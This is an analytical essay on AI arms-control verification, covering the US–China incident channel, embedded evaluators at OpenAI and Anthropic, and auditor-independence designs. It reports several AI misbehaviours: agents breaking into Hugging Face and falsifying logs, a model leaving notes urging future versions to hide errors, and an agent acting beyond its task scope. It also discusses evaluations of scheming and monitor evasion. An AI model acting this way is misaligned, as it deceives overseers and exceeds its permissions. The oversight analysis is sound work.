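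The next contacts also came during a trade dispute. In September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. During President Xi's visit to the United States later that month, the governments agreed to discuss AI risks and benefits, hold another round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account). Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November.

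Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. The two governments' aims overlap on these topics, since neither gains if a terrorist group obtains a biological weapon.

In a November speech, Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue and was setting up the channel with China. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he still expected the two sides only to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese organisations had been renting in overseas data centres, and China objected.

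Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks planned for November.

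The most specific result comes from Bessent, who said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Such a promise would be very hard to verify because it concerns AI in weapons and command systems, where Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of work. The word "involved" is also loose enough that it could cover an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds.

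None of these steps limits the models that either country may build. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe that it can catch up. This looks more like deadlock than a problem of poor inspection technology alone. But the evidence comes from public statements during a trade dispute, when each side had reason to sound unwilling. Either government might want a limit later, for instance after a serious accident.

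### Why reporting an incident is not verification

The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI system in one country accidentally attacked a hospital's computers in the other, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating the attack as deliberate. Both governments would benefit even while they competed.

When a government reports an AI incident, it chooses what to tell the other side. To verify restraint, however, the other side would have to check that a forbidden training run had not happened. Both countries could report every accident honestly while building new models as fast as possible. If a year passed without a report, the other side could not tell whether there had been no incidents or some had gone unreported.

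Under New START, by contrast, each side could check the other's notifications against satellite images and, until 2020, its own inspections. The AI channel has no equivalent. As of late September, the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

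Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. That year, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. A government might hesitate to describe such an incident, because the details could reveal how capable its country's newest models were. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

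## Monitoring agreements among AI developers

A few companies build the most capable AI models, so a treaty on AI would mostly restrict those companies. In 2026 some of them agreed, without a treaty, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with continuing access to its models and records. These evaluators do some of an inspectorate's work, but each company negotiates its own terms with them.

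### How companies differ from states

Restraint costs a company money almost at once, because customers and investors can move to a rival that did not hold back. Companies also guard trade secrets from each other. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The transparency-security trade-off therefore has a commercial version, in which the details a company most wants to hide can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

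Companies have to obey domestic courts, which can order them to hand over documents and fine them for refusing. No one has that power over states such as Iran or North Korea. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the July break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of the whole industry.

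Competition law makes it riskier for AI companies to coordinate. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models might break that rule. A safety motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence because it assumed competition itself was harmful. Agreeing on test methods is probably legally safer than agreeing on release dates, because each company stays free to compete.

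### What the companies seem to want

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. He also committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever other developers did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too.

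These statements fit both an assurance problem and a mixed-motive problem, because in either one a company would rather everyone slow down than everyone race. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know what a company would do if it were sure its rivals had slowed down, and no company has been in that position.

Anthropic's own policy is similarly ambiguous. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company would make this change if it feared being the only one to stop, or if it wanted to protect its sales. The condition also works badly as a rule for a whole industry. Two companies cannot both be well ahead of each other, so if every company required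 such a lead before pausing, at most one would pause, and none would in a close race.

Meta may be in deadlock over a slowdown. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need one, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A public remark while rivals were calling for limits is weak evidence of what Meta would accept in a negotiation. OpenAI has also unilaterally held back a new agent, because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. A company can gain by withholding a faulty product whatever its competitors do, so neither delay shows that the company would accept a shared limit.

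Even in an assurance problem, the number of companies matters. Suppose that six companies accept a limit and that one defector is enough to restart the race. If a company thinks each of the other five is 85% likely to comply, and treats their decisions as independent, it will estimate only a 44% chance that all five comply. That is below the threshold of one half in the earlier assurance example, so the company would break the limit even though it thinks each rival will probably comply. If monitoring raised its confidence in each rival to 95%, the chance would rise to 77% and the company would comply.

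### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

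The Accord is one page long and voluntary. According to Reuters, Trump called it "morally binding", but its text leaves open how the reviews should work. Its reported measures concern how each company manages its own risks and set no common limit on what any company may build. It is a shallow agreement by the definition Downs and colleagues use, and Meta could sign it without accepting a slowdown.

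### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes their tasks and identifies the organisations OpenAI pays.

| Assessor | Task | Payment from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Yes |
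| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour | Yes |
| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed; separately, test OpenAI's monitoring systems | No, though it may accept computing credits |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough; in 2027, study how the results affect release decisions | No, though it may accept computing credits |

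The agreements extend outside review to models still in training. Evaluators used to test the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late to detect scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims, and that outsiders should also examine intermediate versions and the rewards that shaped them. OpenAI has published an example of what such a review might find. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company discovered while training GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had begun leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

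*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of an agreement under which Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it could not assess.

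METR has more freedom to choose what to look for, but its first assessment is narrower, covering only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

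### Who may refuse what

Anthropic had announced an arrangement with METR a month earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describe its terms, which differ from those of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo.

| Term | OpenAI and Apollo | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Code, data and model versions relevant to the agreed questions | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them |
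| Staff | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues |
| What the company may withhold | Information it considers too sensitive or too difficult to provide, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Publication | Apollo publishes its conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential details, including supporting evidence | METR publishes without a company veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
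| Reply to a redaction | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions | METR can publicly dispute it without revealing what Anthropic removed |

OpenAI's terms for conversations with its employees are particularly detailed. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI also says its board's safety committee will receive the full reports and can question the assessors directly.

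Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

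Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

### How the terms compare with the promises

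In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Apollo's pilot does not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

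Von Arx objects that employees can tell assessors about problems the assessors did not know to look for. An assessor confined to agreed questions may answer them correctly and still miss a serious problem elsewhere in the company. IAEA inspectors faced a similar limit before the 1990s because they mainly checked material that states had declared.

OpenAI replied that no standard exists yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are reasonable points about a pilot. But Mowshowitz says that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He thinks OpenAI may be retreating from that promise to the weaker Accord commitments, though he welcomes the work itself, which OpenAI allowed voluntarily.

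Evaluators had published their own demands in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five:

1. Evaluators should be independent. An AI company should not own them, do other significant business with them or make their payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
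3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board, and companies should have only a limited time to request redactions.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unwelcome findings, and funding should continue after such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

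OpenAI meets the second condition fairly well and the fifth poorly. METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to meeting the fifth. But Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will do the work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, which appears to break the first condition. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled on standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

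Under its principles, Apollo should have the same access as an employee, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even where the developer would prefer to hide something unfavourable, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. It accepted much narrower terms for its pilot, which it calls a first step. Apollo can at least tell readers what it did not see, which it considers an essential part of the deal.

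In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, adding names to a list of approved employees would not give evaluators much more information.

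### Independence is about more than payment

Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. The field has a few dozen organisations, so evaluators with the right expertise and no such ties are hard to find.

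METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, conducted with the nonprofit Redwood Research, shows how evaluators' dependence on developers for access can affect a report. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

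The company also controls how long evaluators have to test a model. SecureBio said OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, but then gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

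*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also need some privacy from the company, because outsiders cannot fully trust an evaluation without it. Letting employees watch evaluators work might protect the company's trade secrets, but it would also show the company which problems the evaluators were looking for.

### Separate contracts do not make a shared body

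Each evaluator can monitor its host company and verify some of the company's claims. The contracts do not provide for ruling on compliance or enforcing it, because the companies have not agreed on a rule that binds them all. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models. Even if METR examined the same claims at Anthropic, it could not determine whether there was a violation, because nobody has decided how much evidence of subversion would count as one.

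If Apollo reported in 2027 that OpenAI's training had rewarded subversion, OpenAI might fix the training, and its board or a regulator might press it to do so. Anthropic, Google and Meta would have no agreed response and no vote on the finding. Embarrassment alone may deter a company that depends on public trust, but its competitors' contracts impose no further penalty.

A company could also hesitate to publish bad news about itself while its rivals published nothing, because readers might conclude that the most open company was the most dangerous.

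AI developers have taken some steps towards a shared monitoring arrangement. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise in which it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. The exercise resembled mutual inspection during the Cold War, except that the models were already public, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased one.

METR came closer to a common inspectorate. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several companies that gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a single public report. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a model release. But joining was voluntary, and the companies decided which private information METR could disclose. If companies later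 barred evaluators from working for two rivals, they would prevent this kind of comparison.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years, randomly assigning 233 factories to it and 240 to the existing one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

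Under the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent teams repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the cut came from the heaviest polluters.

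This evidence is unusually strong because the factories were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. But the trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random selection, central payment or repeated measurements made the most difference. The regulator could also penalise factories, which gave them a reason to respond to honest audits.

AI evaluation differs in both respects. A second team can remeasure the particles in a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model was scheming. No AI regulator has equivalent power over the companies in the Accord. The trial also applies more directly to Apollo, Goodfire and Accenture, which the companies pay, than to METR, which depends on the companies for access. Its most useful lesson for AI may be that companies should not choose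 their own assessors, whether or not they pay them.

### Designs that could connect the contracts

| Design | What it would improve | What would remain unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No assessor would depend on one company's fees | Each company would still control access |
| Assigned assessors | Companies could not choose the friendliest evaluator | Few organisations have the skills |
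| Common reporting | Readers could compare companies | A bad result would have no agreed consequence |
| Conditional commitments | No company would have to hold back alone | Companies could still be tempted to cheat |
| Legal backing | Refusing access or ignoring findings could bring penalties | The law would not reach every developer |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to reduce the risk that rivals breach competition law by pooling money. Assessors would also rotate between companies so that they don't become too close to the ones they assess.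 They cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud before it collapsed.

A voluntary fund could still run short if a large contributor stopped paying, as the OPCW's experience shows. Assigning assessors might be harder than raising the money, because the field is small and companies would object to admitting assessors they did not trust with their secrets. Repeating a random share of assessments could help, as it did in Gujarat. If a second team rechecked one report in five and always recognised a false one, an assessor that filed five false reports would have a 67% chance of being caught.

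Common reporting would be the easiest of these designs to adopt. *Audit Cards* (2025) drew on 28 earlier works to propose a template that covers, among other things, who the assessor is, what it could access and who reviewed the work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), suggests principles that would make evaluations comparable. The companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which documents practices its members share in publications such as *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

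A template does not give readers access to evidence that a company keeps private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed an Anthropic risk report that relied heavily on internal tests and a survey of how employees used its models. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions depended on private information, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that information out. Readers therefore have to trust both organisations on those points.

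### Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A company could promise to observe a limit once named rivals have made the same promise and an outside assessor has confirmed that they are keeping it. All the companies can meet this condition at the same time, which is not true of Anthropic's condition of having a significant lead.

In an assurance problem, a promise to hold back only once everyone has joined removes most of the risk of signing first. In a mixed-motive problem, the promise can start an agreement but cannot sustain it alone. Monitoring would have to continue, and the promise would have to lapse if assessors caught anyone cheating.

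Deadlock is harder to deal with. If the promise took effect only once every developer had joined, a company that opposed any slowdown could block it by refusing to join. Negotiators could let the promise take effect once, say, four of six companies had joined. But if one of the other two was close behind the leaders, the four might be unwilling to slow down without it.

Companies also rewrite their promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of safety measures before releasing a model that needed the current level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released such a model without fully meeting the original promise. Anthropic said it had replaced the 2023 policy in 2024, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger the next level. A policy gives rivals little assurance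 if the company can revise it. A contract between companies would bind them more firmly, but a contract to delay products is the kind competition authorities would be most likely to challenge.

### What a law could add

A government could solve the competition problem by writing the limit into law or by exempting specific safety agreements. A law could also require companies to admit assessors and could specify who may see the full reports. Kokotajlo argues that evaluators will not gain enough bargaining power without a legal mandate. NPR reported that no law required outside evaluations of AI and that the EU's AI Act only recommended them. Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice requires independent assessments in certain cases, but companies choose whether to sign the code.

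Anthropic compared METR's researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order changes, while METR can only publish its findings. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objected that large banks have whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer.

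Government institutes could provide some of the missing staff. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The US center found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. It combined them with another attack to take over the computer systems the agent was using, and this worked about half the time. Public institutes don't depend on fees from the companies, but these agreements gave them no power to require access.

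President Trump praised AI executives in the autumn of 2026 for their "tremendous self-policing", so a federal mandate seemed unlikely at the time. An American law would also do little to restrain developers that work and sell entirely outside the United States. Companies that fear falling behind Chinese rivals could accept inspections under such a law and still refuse to limit development until a similar limit applied in China.
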